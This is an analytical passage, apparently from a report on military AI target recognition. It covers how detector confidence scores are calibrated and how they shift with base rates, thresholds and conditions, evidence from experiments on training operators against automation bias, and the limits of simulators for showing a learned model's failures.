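The result also depends on what the testers count as correct. A detection usually counts if its class matches and its box overlaps the true one by a set amount. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) argues that this overlap rule fails for objects as tiny as people in infrared pictures taken from drones. Labels can also be wrong. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), some detectors' results improved after researchers added missing labels to a set of driving images, presumably because correct detections no longer counted as false alarms. In a military test, a model would lose marks for finding a camouflaged vehicle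 that the labellers had overlooked. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) identifies ambiguous pictures, on which experts disagree, as another source of calibration error.

### Temperature scaling and its limits

Temperature scaling is the simplest way to correct a model's scores. Developers divide every logit by the same number, the temperature $T$, which they choose so that the scores fit a set of labelled examples kept out of training. With $T = 2$, the logits in the tank example become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the score for tank falls from 0.84 to 0.63. The order of the scores doesn't change, so the model still answers "tank" and its accuracy stays the same. In one of Guo and colleagues' tests, on small photographs in 100 classes, temperature scaling cut a network's ECE from 16.5 to 1.3 per cent.

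The method assumes that the examples used to choose $T$ come from the same distribution as the images the model will see later. If developers choose $T$ on summer pictures, the software still divides by that number in snow. Scores are often poorly calibrated in such cases. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors in unfamiliar conditions, reports that wrong detections may get high scores and correct ones low scores. The size of the error can also vary with the object's class and size, so an operator can't correct for it by subtracting ten points from every score.

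*Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on two detectors for self-driving cars, one using cameras and the other lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The researchers fitted several corrections on ordinary driving data, then tested them on further ordinary data and on artificially degraded versions of it. The table shows the calibration error in per cent.

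| Correction | Camera, ordinary data | Camera, degraded data | Lidar, ordinary data | Lidar, degraded data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| Temperature scaling, fitted separately for each class | 5.3 | 10.3 | 7.8 | 13.4 |
| Isotonic regression (a more flexible correction), also by class | 3.0 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 7.1 |
| Isotonic regression that also allows for how unfamiliar an object looks | 3.0 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 6.9 |

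All the corrections still helped on degraded data, but much less. With temperature scaling, the camera detector's error on degraded data was higher than its uncorrected error on ordinary data. The last row is the researchers' own method, which closed only a little of the gap. A change of city harmed calibration less. When they trained and corrected the camera detector on scenes from Boston and tested it in Singapore, the error was 5.1 per cent with isotonic regression and 3.6 per cent with their method. Calibration can therefore hold in a new place, but someone has to test whether it does.

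A model's confidence may not fall when its surroundings are unfamiliar to it. *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026) tested darkened, blurred and otherwise altered inputs, and the model's own confidence was barely better than chance at distinguishing them from normal ones.

### Newer models that take typed requests

An ordinary detector can find only a fixed list of classes. An open-vocabulary detector searches for whatever the user types, which could appeal to a force that has just encountered a new kind of vehicle and has few labelled pictures of it. Soon and Hsieh (2026), in *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture*, tested three of these detectors on everyday photographs. In one of them, the average score was 0.52 for large objects and 0.18 for small ones, with the same wording for each class. Less specific wording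 also lowered the average score for the same large objects, from 0.40 when the request named the class, such as "a dog", to 0.19 when it was "an object".

Scores from different models aren't comparable. *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?* (2026) reports that the best threshold for pictures of plants ranged from 0.10 for one open-vocabulary model to 0.41 for another. The same object could score 0.78 with one wording of the prompt and 0.15 with another. An operator who has learned to trust anything above 0.4 on one system would have to learn a new threshold for the next.

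Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, can be worse. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, Erol (2026) tested a model with about seven billion parameters, compressed to run on small hardware, on 2,000 questions about photographs. Its average confidence was 0.999, but it answered only 55.6 per cent of the questions correctly. Erol warns that his way of computing confidence from short answers may explain part of this. Whatever the cause, an operator can't use a score that is almost always close to 0.999 to tell right answers from wrong ones. A much smaller model was underconfident when it wrote captions. Most of its scores were between 0.37 and 0.63, although 92 per cent of the captions passed a lenient test.

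Developers can also train such a model to state its confidence in words. *VL-Calibration* (2026) proposes separate figures for what the model sees and how it reasons, because a single figure can hide doubt about the image when the reasoning is fluent. This training lowers the ECE, so a buyer who looked only at that measure would see an improvement. But in the tests that *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) reports, the stated confidence didn't track the quality of the model's intermediate steps any better, and it tracked the visual steps least well.

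### The same score where targets are rare

Even a well-calibrated score depends on the base rate, the share of observed objects that are targets. Suppose developers calibrate a model on a test range where half the vehicles are targets, and nine out of ten vehicles given a target score of 0.90 are targets. The operator then uses the same model over a road where only 5 per cent of vehicles are targets.

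Suppose that 500 of 1,000 vehicles on the range are targets, and that 90 of the targets (18 per cent) and 10 of the other vehicles (2 per cent) get a score of 0.90. On the road, only 50 of 1,000 vehicles are targets. If the same percentages hold, 9 targets and 19 other vehicles get 0.90, so only 32 per cent of the vehicles with that score are targets.

Odds give the same answer more quickly. A probability of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1. To adjust for a new place, multiply these odds by the local odds of meeting a target and divide by the odds in the test:

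$$\text{new odds} = \frac{0.90}{0.10} \times \frac{0.05/0.95}{0.50/0.50} = 9 \times 0.0526 \approx 0.47$$

The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds, so it is 0.47/1.47, or about 32 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the share of targets that get 0.90 is the same in both places, and that the share of harmless vehicles that get it is too. If the road carries many lorries loaded with pipes, which resemble rocket launchers, more than 2 per cent of the harmless vehicles might get 0.90, and the true figure would then be below 32 per cent. If most of the traffic is motorcycles, the true figure would probably be above 32 per cent.

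The table repeats the calculation for other base rates, again for a model calibrated where half the vehicles are targets.

| Local share of targets | Real probability at a score of 0.90 | Real probability at a score of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 90% | 99% |
| 20% | 69% | 96% |
| 10% | 50% | 92% |
| 5% | 32% | 84% |
| 1% | 8% | 50% |

The correction can raise or lower the score. If scouts have already identified an enemy column, nearly every vehicle in it may be a target, so 0.90 is too low. The same score is much too high for ordinary traffic, where few vehicles are targets. Patriot crews faced a similar problem in 2003, when friendly flights vastly outnumbered real missiles.

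In practice, nobody knows the local base rate exactly. If intelligence staff put it between 5 and 20 per cent, a score of 0.90 means a 32 to 69 per cent chance that the vehicle is a target. That range is wide, but it is less misleading than the number on the screen. Staff shouldn't estimate the base rate by counting the model's own detections, because in the example above they would count 19 harmless vehicles as targets along with the 9 real ones.

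More evidence can raise the probability again if it is independent. If a different sensor gives a reading that is nine times as likely for a target as for another vehicle, the odds rise from 0.47 to about 4.3, a probability of 81 per cent. A second frame from the same camera adds much less, because whatever misled the model in the first frame is probably still in view.

### What the threshold hides

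Operators see only the detections that score above the display threshold. Someone has to choose that threshold, and the choice is a judgement about which mistakes matter more. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, express it as the number of false alarms, $\lambda$, that the user would accept to avoid one missed object. If a box has a calibrated probability $p$ of being real, hiding it has an expected cost of $\lambda p$ and showing it has an expected cost of $1-p$. The software should therefore show the box when

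$$p \geq \frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

A team searching for rocket launchers before they fire might accept nine false alarms for each launcher found, which puts the threshold at 0.10. When the decision is whether to attack, acting on a false alarm could kill a family in a car. Someone who considers that nine times as bad as missing a launcher would want a threshold of 0.90. A single display setting can't be right for both tasks. The rule also works only if $p$ is calibrated for the place and the weather.

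Viewing conditions change how many misses and false alarms a given threshold produces. Taylor and colleagues aimed to miss no more than 20 per cent of the objects in driving pictures. A threshold set on clear-day pictures missed 28 to 36 per cent at night. Lowering it to restore the 20 per cent rate produced between 43 and 117 false alarms per image, too many for anyone to check by eye. The work is still in progress and uses a general-purpose detector. A model trained on night pictures should do better, but it would still have to trade misses against false alarms.

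A confidence threshold is most likely to hide small and distant objects. In an example from Soon and Hsieh, a detector correctly boxed three small objects but gave them scores of 0.08, 0.11 and 0.09, so a threshold of 0.3 would hide all three. They had to lower the threshold to 0.13 to find half of the small objects, while a threshold of 0.48 was enough to find half of the large ones. Even the best possible separate threshold for small objects hardly improved the overall results, because correct and incorrect boxes had such similar scores.

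A detector with a low ECE can still miss many objects, because ECE covers only the boxes that the detector produces. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime driving scenes and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Calibration got worse in bad conditions for two detectors. For the other three, all from the YOLO family of fast detectors, ECE stayed below 3 per cent throughout and was slightly lower at night than on clear days. Yet the smallest YOLO model found only 5 of the 57 buses at night (9 per cent), compared with 49 per cent in clear weather. The night pictures came from a different dataset, so darkness may not explain the whole drop, but the same detectors did about as well on that dataset's foggy pictures as in clear weather.

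*Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) points out that detectors don't estimate the probability that an area is unoccupied. A screen with no detections therefore has no confidence score for developers to calibrate. Operators need a separate test result that shows how often the model misses each kind of object.

### What the score does not cover

A score of 0.90 for "tank" concerns only how well an image fits one of the model's classes. It leaves out several things that matter before an attack:

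- **Objects of a kind the model never saw.** Softmax shares out the whole score among the classes the model knows. If it knows only tanks, lorries and cars, a combine harvester has to be one of them, and it may get a high score.
- **Deliberate deception.** Calibration describes how often the model was right about the objects in its test. An enemy who builds decoys chooses objects that the model will get wrong, so the old success rate no longer applies. A convincing inflatable tank should get a high score, because it looks like a tank.
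- **Whether the object may lawfully be attacked.** The tank may be friendly, or its crew may be surrendering. Neither fact need change the score.
- **Who is nearby.** The score for a vehicle says nothing about people beside it. A separate detector for people may miss many of them. The best of Mahin and colleagues' detectors by overall accuracy in clear weather found 55 per cent of the people in clear scenes and 36 per cent at night.

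### What an operator could learn in an hour

Operators can learn this without studying softmax. An instructor could build a useful lesson around a one-page card for the model version in use, and spend the first fifteen minutes on how the developers tested it. The card would list the sensor, height, distance, season, region and kinds of target used in testing, and how often the model missed each kind. It would also give the share of targets in the test, because nobody can correct for the local base rate without it. Each new version would need a new card, since an update may change what a given score means.

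Trainees could spend the next half hour on base rates. They would use counters or a sketch to work through the example of the 28 vehicles, then convert scores for places they might be sent using a printed table like the one above, so they don't need to memorise the formula. They need to ask the intelligence staff what share of the vehicles in the area are likely to be targets, and to treat the answer as a range.

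The last fifteen minutes would cover when to disregard the number:

- The weather, sensor or distance isn't on the card.
- The object may be of a kind that the model was never trained on.
- There is reason to expect decoys.
- Nearly everything on the screen has the same score.
- The question is whether an attack would be lawful, or who else is there.

In these cases the operator should treat the vehicle as unidentified and look for other evidence, as if the model had not marked it. They should also keep searching the parts of the picture the model has not marked.

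## Does teaching operators about a model's limits improve their decisions?

Experiments suggest that teaching people how a model fails improves their decisions somewhat. Some kinds of training have cut errors by a third or more, but mostly errors of the kind the training covered, and people still made plenty of mistakes afterwards. These experiments used students and simulators with simple programmed aids. Two newer experiments on AI advice in a military task have much larger samples, and one includes military participants, but they measured what people already knew about AI and didn't teach them anything.

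### What an imperfect aid does to its user

Psychologists divide automation bias into two kinds of error. An omission error is missing something because the machine didn't flag it. A commission error is acting on a wrong output without checking it, or even though other information contradicts it.

Skitka measured both in *Automation*, a report for NASA. In her first experiment, 80 students in a simplified cockpit simulation followed a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and gauges. Half of them also had an automated monitor that announced events and recommended which button to press. Out of 100 events, the monitor missed six and gave the wrong instruction for another six. Skitka had told these students that the monitor was imperfect and that the map and gauges were always right.

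Students with the monitor did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 events, compared with 84 for those without it. But they missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed only 0.18. Students with the monitor also obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen.

These students underestimated the monitor, guessing on average that it announced 81 per cent of events when it actually announced 94 per cent. They relied on it anyway. Those who thought it gave more wrong instructions tended to make fewer errors of both kinds, but a correlation among about 40 students can't show that the belief made them careful.

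### Explaining automation bias to people

Skitka's second experiment tested training directly. Its 144 students worked in 48 two-person crews or as 48 individuals, and all of them learned that the monitor could fail. She told one group that they could check its instructions against the gauges and map, and another that they must. A third group also had to check, and she explained to them what omission and commission errors are, why people make them and how to avoid them. Half the participants saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

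On average, the students who were free to check followed 3.84 of the six wrong instructions and those ordered to check followed 3.31, but the difference was not reliable. The students who had learned about the errors followed 2.59, a third fewer than the first group. That reduction is about three-quarters of a standard deviation, a large effect for a short briefing. Still, these students followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions minutes after hearing why people follow them.

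No form of training made a significant difference to omission errors, and participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events. The "Verify" prompt affected neither kind of error. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same split between the two kinds of error in the journal version of the crew study.

A likely reason is that a wrong instruction gives people a specific moment to check, but to catch a missing alert they have to keep scanning while nothing seems to be happening and the joystick needs their attention. If this is right, a drone operator will find it easier to question the boxes on the screen than to keep searching the parts of the picture that have no boxes.

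Adding a second person made no difference to either error, which is a problem for armed forces that rely on crews to catch each other's mistakes. The co-pilots in this experiment were also doing multiplication problems, and the pairs were students with only a few minutes of practice. A drilled crew with clearly divided duties might do better. But Skitka also mentions a parallel NASA study that found automation bias in professional pilots flying in pairs.

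### Letting trainees meet the failures

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey of the Berlin Institute of Technology tested training that was more demanding than a briefing. They paid 24 engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. The students could check the aid by clicking on tank levels, gas flows and graphs.

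All the students spent a four-hour session learning to find and manage faults by hand. In a second session they learned to use the aid, and the researchers warned them that it could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half the students, the aid worked perfectly during this training. For the other half, it did not report two of ten faults, and the researchers gave feedback on fault detection after each 20-minute unit so that they would notice the misses.

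In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only had the warning, 80 per cent failed to notice in time, compared with 18 per cent of those who had met missed alarms in training. The groups were tiny (18 per cent seems to be two people out of eleven), so the size of the effect is uncertain, though a difference this large is unlikely to be chance. When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, 22 per cent of the warned group and 18 per cent of the other group failed to notice. The gap had narrowed apparently because the warned group had learned from experiencing the first miss.

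The training did not reduce commission errors. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the test, 74 per cent of participants ordered the wrong repair, and the groups barely differed. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by the Berlin group, in which trainees experienced wrong diagnoses instead of missed alarms. Those trainees later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only received a warning, but they were no more watchful when the aid gave no alarm. People seem to learn to distrust only the function that they have seen fail.

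*Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, examines how long people stay careful after seeing an aid fail. In an experiment with 88 engineering students, nine of the 44 who had never seen the aid give a wrong diagnosis accepted the first one (20 per cent). Of the 44 who had seen one at the start of the session, two accepted the next (5 per cent). Whether five or twenty correct diagnoses came in between made no significant difference. This is encouraging, but twenty correct diagnoses took only two hours, and a crew might go months without seeing the aid make an error.

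In the same experiment, 11 people accepted the final wrong diagnosis, and five of them had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Four of these five could not correctly report what the readings had shown. In a related Berlin experiment, 11 of the 18 people who followed a wrong diagnosis had also looked at all the necessary data. They went through the checking procedure without taking in the result. An evaluator who gives a "Go" because the trainee opened the right page would pass all of them, so asking the trainee what the page showed would be a better test.

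*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". These results are compatible with that conclusion if "prevented" is taken literally, because training and earlier failures reduced particular errors but usually did not eliminate them. In the 88-student experiment, none of the 22 people who saw a wrong diagnosis followed by five correct ones accepted the next wrong one, but two of the 22 who saw twenty correct ones did.

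### General knowledge of AI

The aids in those simulators followed a script. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds for each picture and some of the aircraft's features were obscured. After each answer, most saw a recommendation attributed to either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their minds.

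In the main result, people with the least background in AI had an estimated 20 per cent chance of changing an answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25 per cent for people who knew a little and fell to 16 per cent for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their understanding. In their view, novices are wary of AI, people with a little knowledge rely on it too much, and people with a lot rely on it about the right amount.

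The evidence for the curve is stronger than the evidence for its interpretation. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right, so a changed answer was not necessarily a mistake. People with the most AI background changed their answers least, even less than the novices, but this measure alone can't show whether that reflects good judgement or stubbornness. Only 25 participants answered both AI knowledge questions correctly, so the upper end of the curve is also based on few people.

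Nobody in the experiment took a course, either, and people who know a lot about AI differ from other people in many ways. The curve therefore doesn't show that a short AI-literacy course would move soldiers to the 25 per cent peak, or that a longer one would move them safely past it. It is a reason to test such courses before relying on them.

### The West Point comparison

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the aircraft task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. For the main comparison, they used the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the AI's advice against the picture.

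Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice about half as often as the civilians did, in 3.9 per cent of these trials against 9.0 per cent. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When the researchers looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age, sex and skill at the task, the rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

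The cadets also paid more attention than the civilians to how well tested the adviser was. Some recommendations came with a note that the AI or analyst had had "extensive testing and training", and others with a note that testing was still under way. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases after the first note and 4.6 per cent after the second, while the civilians' rates were almost the same (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). The paper's tables give overall switching rates about twice as high as those in its text, so the contrast between the groups is safer to use than the percentages themselves. The notes described testing in general terms, so the results don't show what cadets would do with a confidence score for each picture.

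Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may explain the cadets' better judgement, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. Their analysis gives some reason to doubt that AI education was responsible, because participants with more AI background were no less likely to follow wrong advice. Cadets made fewer errors even after the researchers controlled for AI background. Their better judgement may come from general military training, the kind of person West Point admits, or how seriously cadets take a military task that their course director has asked them to do. The civilians also took the survey three years before the cadets, when most people had not yet used a chatbot.

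This is still the most relevant evidence for armed forces, because the participants were future officers. It suggests that young soldiers are not especially prone to obeying a machine, but instructors can't use it to choose which lesson to teach.

### Could warnings make people ignore a good system?

Training that focuses on a model's failures might teach operators to reject correct outputs. Suppose a model classifies 95 of 100 vehicles correctly. An operator who accepts every output makes five mistakes. If training leads the operator to catch three of those five but also to overrule ten correct outputs, the operator makes twelve. This trade-off may be worthwhile if wrongly attacking a car is much worse than missing a launcher, but commanders should know about it.

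Kahn and colleagues call the rejection of good advice "algorithm aversion" and cite USS Vincennes as an example. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew overrode it.

In their experiment, cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent. The real rate of aversion could be far lower, because the researchers seem to have included rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer, although the text describes the analysis as limited to contradictory advice. The cadets played 1,180 easy rounds and received AI advice in about 44 per cent of them, or roughly 520, close to the researchers' total of 516. The researchers counted advice as followed only when the person switched answers, so a cadet who identified an aircraft correctly, saw the AI give the same answer and kept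 it would count as having rejected good advice.

The aircraft task is also a poor test of whether people underuse a good system, because the advice was wrong about half the time. When there are only two possible answers, such advice is no better than a coin toss, so people lose nothing on average by ignoring it.

The Berlin experiments offer somewhat better evidence. Among the 88 students, trust fell sharply after one wrong diagnosis and took about twenty correct ones to partly recover, without reaching the level of the group that had seen no failure. Yet the distrustful students kept using the aid. They checked 97 per cent of the readings they needed, compared with 92 per cent in the other group, and didn't take significantly longer, which is close to what an instructor would want. The measures of interest in Skitka's crew study were errors on the events where the monitor failed, so it doesn't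 show whether the students who had learned about automation bias also ignored more good instructions.

The objection is plausible, but the evidence that training causes underuse is weak. Instructors could test this quite easily for their own system by including plenty of correct outputs in every exercise and counting how often trainees reject those, as well as how often they accept wrong ones. The share of failures in training matters too. In Bahner and colleagues' training, the aid failed on two faults in ten, close to the three in fourteen of the test. A crew that trains with failures in every fifth case and then receives a system that fails once in a thousand may start out much too suspicious.

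### Four ways to teach the same thing

None of these experiments puts the main methods side by side, so the comparison has to be indirect.

| Method | What happened | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Telling people that the system makes errors | Students with only this warning obeyed 3.84 of 6 wrong instructions (Skitka), and 80% missed the first silent failure (Bahner and colleagues) | How much worse they would have done without a warning, since everyone had one |
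| Showing how it fails | Explaining the two kinds of error cut commission errors by a third; meeting a failure first-hand cut errors of the same type by more | Whether examples on paper work as well as failures in a simulator |
| Practice with feedback | Berlin trainees who met missed alarms also got feedback on which faults they had found | How much of the benefit came from the feedback |
| Deciding before seeing the output | Everyone in the aircraft experiments did this, and cadets still switched to a wrong answer in about 8% of cases of wrong advice, civilians in 18% | Whether they would have done worse if they had seen the advice first |

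Telling people that the system makes errors is the cheapest method and appears to be the weakest. The students in Skitka's and Bahner's experiments heard only that the aid could fail, not how often, and giving them an error rate might have helped a little more.

Training works best when trainees experience failures first-hand, provided they experience every kind that matters. Bahner and colleagues recommend covering each automated function and its possible failures. For a target-recognition model, that means missed vehicles as well as wrong labels, and probably several types of each.

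Having operators decide before they see the AI's advice forces them to look at the picture and leaves a record of what they thought. This suits a drone operator judging one vehicle. A targeting team with hundreds of detections to review could do it only for a sample, and a crew under missile attack may not have time for it at all. It also depends on the operator being able to make the judgement alone. In the aircraft experiments, people were about one percentage point less likely to switch their answer after AI advice for each additional practice round they had got right. Confidence in one's own judgement seems to offer some protection against wrong advice, though it would also make a person slower to accept a justified correction.

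### From students to trained crews

The basic errors carry over to professionals. The 2010 review found automation bias in experts as well as novices, and in teams as well as individuals. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested for these errors in pilots of aircraft with computerised "glass" cockpits. Their attempt to make some pilots feel more accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but the study doesn't show how to produce that attitude in pilots who lack it. Pilots also tended to "remember" warning signs that were never there, so debriefings after exercises should use recordings and not rely on the crew's memory.

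The benefits of training are less certain to carry over to combat, because the experiments made checking easy. Skitka's students had gauges that were always right, and the Berlin students could open any reading they liked. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did query the aircraft's identification system, and the lack of an answer seemed to confirm the computer's mistake. Teaching operators to check the model won't help much if they have no reliable source to check it against.

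Operators also need time. The Berlin participants could work through several readings before they ordered a repair, while the Patriot crew had a minute at most. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, participants switched their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which gave them less time or hid more of the aircraft. That increase is small, but the participants were not in danger. Combat would probably push people further towards accepting whatever the screen shows.

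The systems in these experiments failed far more often than any force would accept in the field. Skitka's monitor was wrong or silent in 12 of 100 events. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. A crew with an excellent model might therefore check its outputs less than the students did, and the training would have to remain effective through months of correct outputs, which none of these experiments tested.

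Real crews would quite possibly gain more from failure training than the Berlin students did. They know their equipment, practise together for months, and have far better reasons to be careful than a student earning course credit. To find out, researchers would have to run the experiment with qualified crews on the system they actually use, and include a comparison group that had ordinary training.

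Failure training is harder to prepare for a learned model. The Berlin researchers knew how their aid would fail because they had programmed the failures. With a target-recognition model, an instructor can show a crew only the failures that testers have already found, and the training may give little protection against the rest. If one version mostly mislabels vehicles and the retrained version mostly misses them, the Berlin results suggest that a crew trained on the first would be guarding against the wrong error.

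## What can simulators teach about a learned system?

The Berlin students encountered their aid's failures in a simulator. Weapon crews will mostly have to do the same, because real misidentifications are too rare and too dangerous to train on. A simulator can show crews what a model's known failures look like and let them practise responding. It is much worse at showing how often those failures happen, and the fielded model may fail in other ways.

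### The main kinds of military simulator

Desktop trainers run on ordinary computers. Examples include the Patriot decision trainer that Army researchers validated and the ones Ukrainian drone pilots practise on. They are cheap enough for a soldier to repeat an exercise many times, and they suit skills that depend more on judgement than on the feel of the equipment.

Crew simulators reproduce a whole workstation or cockpit. In the US Navy's Joint Simulation Environment, pilots sit in mock cockpits surrounded by domed screens, according to NextGen Defense. NAVAIR, the Navy's aviation systems command, says hundreds of pilots use it each year. F-35 pilots have practised tactics there with simulated uncrewed aircraft.

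Built-in trainers feed simulated signals to the weapon's own consoles, so a crew can practise in the field on the controls they will use in combat. Live exercises can also include simulated forces, such as when a pilot flies a real aircraft against a computer-simulated enemy.

An exercise that uses real equipment can still be unrealistic in parts. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) divides a test of a self-driving car into six components, including the scene, the sensing and the driving computer, each of which can be real or simulated. By the same reasoning, a built-in weapon trainer has real controls but an artificial sensor picture, and the picture matters most for a crew learning about a target-recognition model. Similarly, engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies that test automated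 vehicles, said that a simulator may be good enough for testing how a vehicle plans its route but not how it perceives its surroundings.

### Running the model or imitating it

Simulator builders can copy a programmed classifier's rules, and the copy will make the same mistakes as the original on the same radar tracks. A learned model has no short list of rules to copy, so the builders can either install the fielded model and feed it rendered images or write a script that imitates its behaviour.

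Suppose a drone crew is searching a simulated village for rocket launchers. If the simulator runs the fielded model, the boxes and scores on the screen are that model's outputs, and they change as the drone moves. The crew may discover a failure that nobody knew about. But the model is processing computer graphics, and it may miss a launcher that it would detect in a real picture.

A script is given the launchers' locations in advance, so the instructor can have it hide one, or mislabel a lorry just when the crew is busiest. Every crew can take the same test, and the training centre doesn't need a copy of a secret model. But trainees meet only the failures the scriptwriters thought of. The scriptwriters must also choose a confidence score for each mistake. If they always choose low ones, trainees will learn that a high score is safe, which is often untrue of real models.

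Instructors could also run the fielded model over recorded footage. Trainees would then see the model's real errors and scores, but they couldn't fly round a building for a second look, because the footage contains only what the original drone recorded. This method suits analysts, who judge images, more than pilots, who decide where to look.

### How rendered images change the errors

Lambertenghi and colleagues explain that a simulator gives testers false confidence if it is easier than reality, and false alarms if it produces failures that don't occur in reality. It could mislead a crew in the same ways. Which error occurs probably depends in part on which images the developers used to train the model.

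Lim, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real*, rebuilt recorded drives through two South Korean districts in a simulator with matching roads, buildings and vehicles. They ran three detectors trained on real images on both the real frames and the rendered copies, and scored each detector by mean average precision (mAP), which rises as a detector finds more objects and falls as it makes false detections. *A Synthetic-Driven Vision System for Assembly Step Recognition* (2026) reports recall, the share of objects found, for a detector trained only on synthetic images.

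| Detector | Trained on | Measure | Synthetic test images | Real test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D (driving) | Real images | mAP | 24.8% | 52.2% |
| DETR3D (driving) | Real images | mAP | 30.8% | 53.4% |
| PETR (driving) | Real images | mAP | 31.1% | 60.4% |
| Assembly detector | Synthetic images | Recall | 98.5% | 75.5% |

The driving detectors scored roughly half as high on the rendered frames as on real images. Some of the loss came from simulated vehicles being slightly out of position. When Lim and colleagues used a generative model to make the renderings look more like photographs, the detectors kept 59 to 69 per cent of their real-image scores. A crew that practised on such a simulator would see the model fail more often than it really does.

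The assembly detector would give the opposite impression. Someone who watched it only on synthetic images would think it hardly ever missed an object, but it missed a quarter of the real ones. This could happen with weapons too, because armed forces often have few pictures of the equipment they want to recognise. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026), a review by Dutch and Swedish defence researchers, describes synthetic images as an increasingly common supplement to real ones. If developers train a weapon's model on pictures from the same graphics software as the crew's simulator, the model may look much better in the crew's training than in combat.

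Thermal images are especially hard to imitate. Liiv, Soodla and colleagues (2026), in *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery*, trained a detector on 20,000 synthetic images, and it scored 0.463 mAP on real ones. The same detector reached 0.698 after training on only 100 real images. Real drones heat up unevenly, and thermal cameras add noise and stretch the contrast to suit the scene, while the simulated drones were fairly uniform shapes. Liiv and colleagues say their images only approximated thermal physics, so a better renderer might do well. Real cameras also differed a lot from one another, which suggests that a crew's simulator should copy the particular camera on their weapon.

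Developers can often narrow the gap by retraining a model with a little real data. *Leveraging Synthetic Data for Enhancing Egocentric Hand-Object Interaction Detection* (2026) reports that this cut the gap from 35 per cent to about 1 per cent on one dataset. Simulator builders have to improve the rendered images instead, because if they retrained the model on those images, the crew would practise with a different model from the one in the weapon.

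Some results are more encouraging. In *A performance contextualization approach to validating camera models for robot simulation* (2022), a detector trained on real pictures of cones behaved almost the same in a simulated copy of the laboratory. *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation* (2024) found that, as one car hid more of another, errors changed in a similar way in synthetic and real pictures (rank correlation 0.91), though the researchers made the "real" pictures by cutting and pasting photographs of cars. If this holds more widely, an instructor could use a simulator to teach that half-hidden vehicles are harder to recognise, but not what percentage the model gets wrong.

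Good results can also come from unusually favourable conditions. According to *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022), earlier successes in recognising military vehicles by radar relied on simulations in which the vehicles' equipment and positions almost exactly matched the test measurements. Nobody will have that much information about an enemy's vehicles.

A simulator may also leave things out. The virtual road junctions in *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026) contained no walking pedestrians, so a crew that trained on them would not learn how the model handles a person crossing the road. *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) compared a simulated robot with a physical one and found 28 disturbances that looked harmless in simulation but sent the physical robot out of bounds. Hofmeijer and colleagues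 doubt that the gap between simulation and reality can close completely, because some real-world variation is unpredictable.

### Failures that most trainees never see

Even a perfect copy of the model and its surroundings would leave a problem of numbers. If a failure occurs with probability $p$ in each run, independently of the other runs, the chance of not seeing it in $n$ runs is

$$(1-p)^n$$

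If a failure happens once in 500 runs, a trainee who does 50 runs has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing it, or $(499/500)^{50}$. The trainee would need about 1,500 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. At ten minutes each, those runs would take 250 hours, more than the Marine Corps' entire requirement for an attack-drone operator.

Sharing failures across a class helps a little. A class of 20 would see two failures on average in 1,000 runs, and the instructor could replay them for everyone. But the class would still have about a one-in-seven chance of seeing none.

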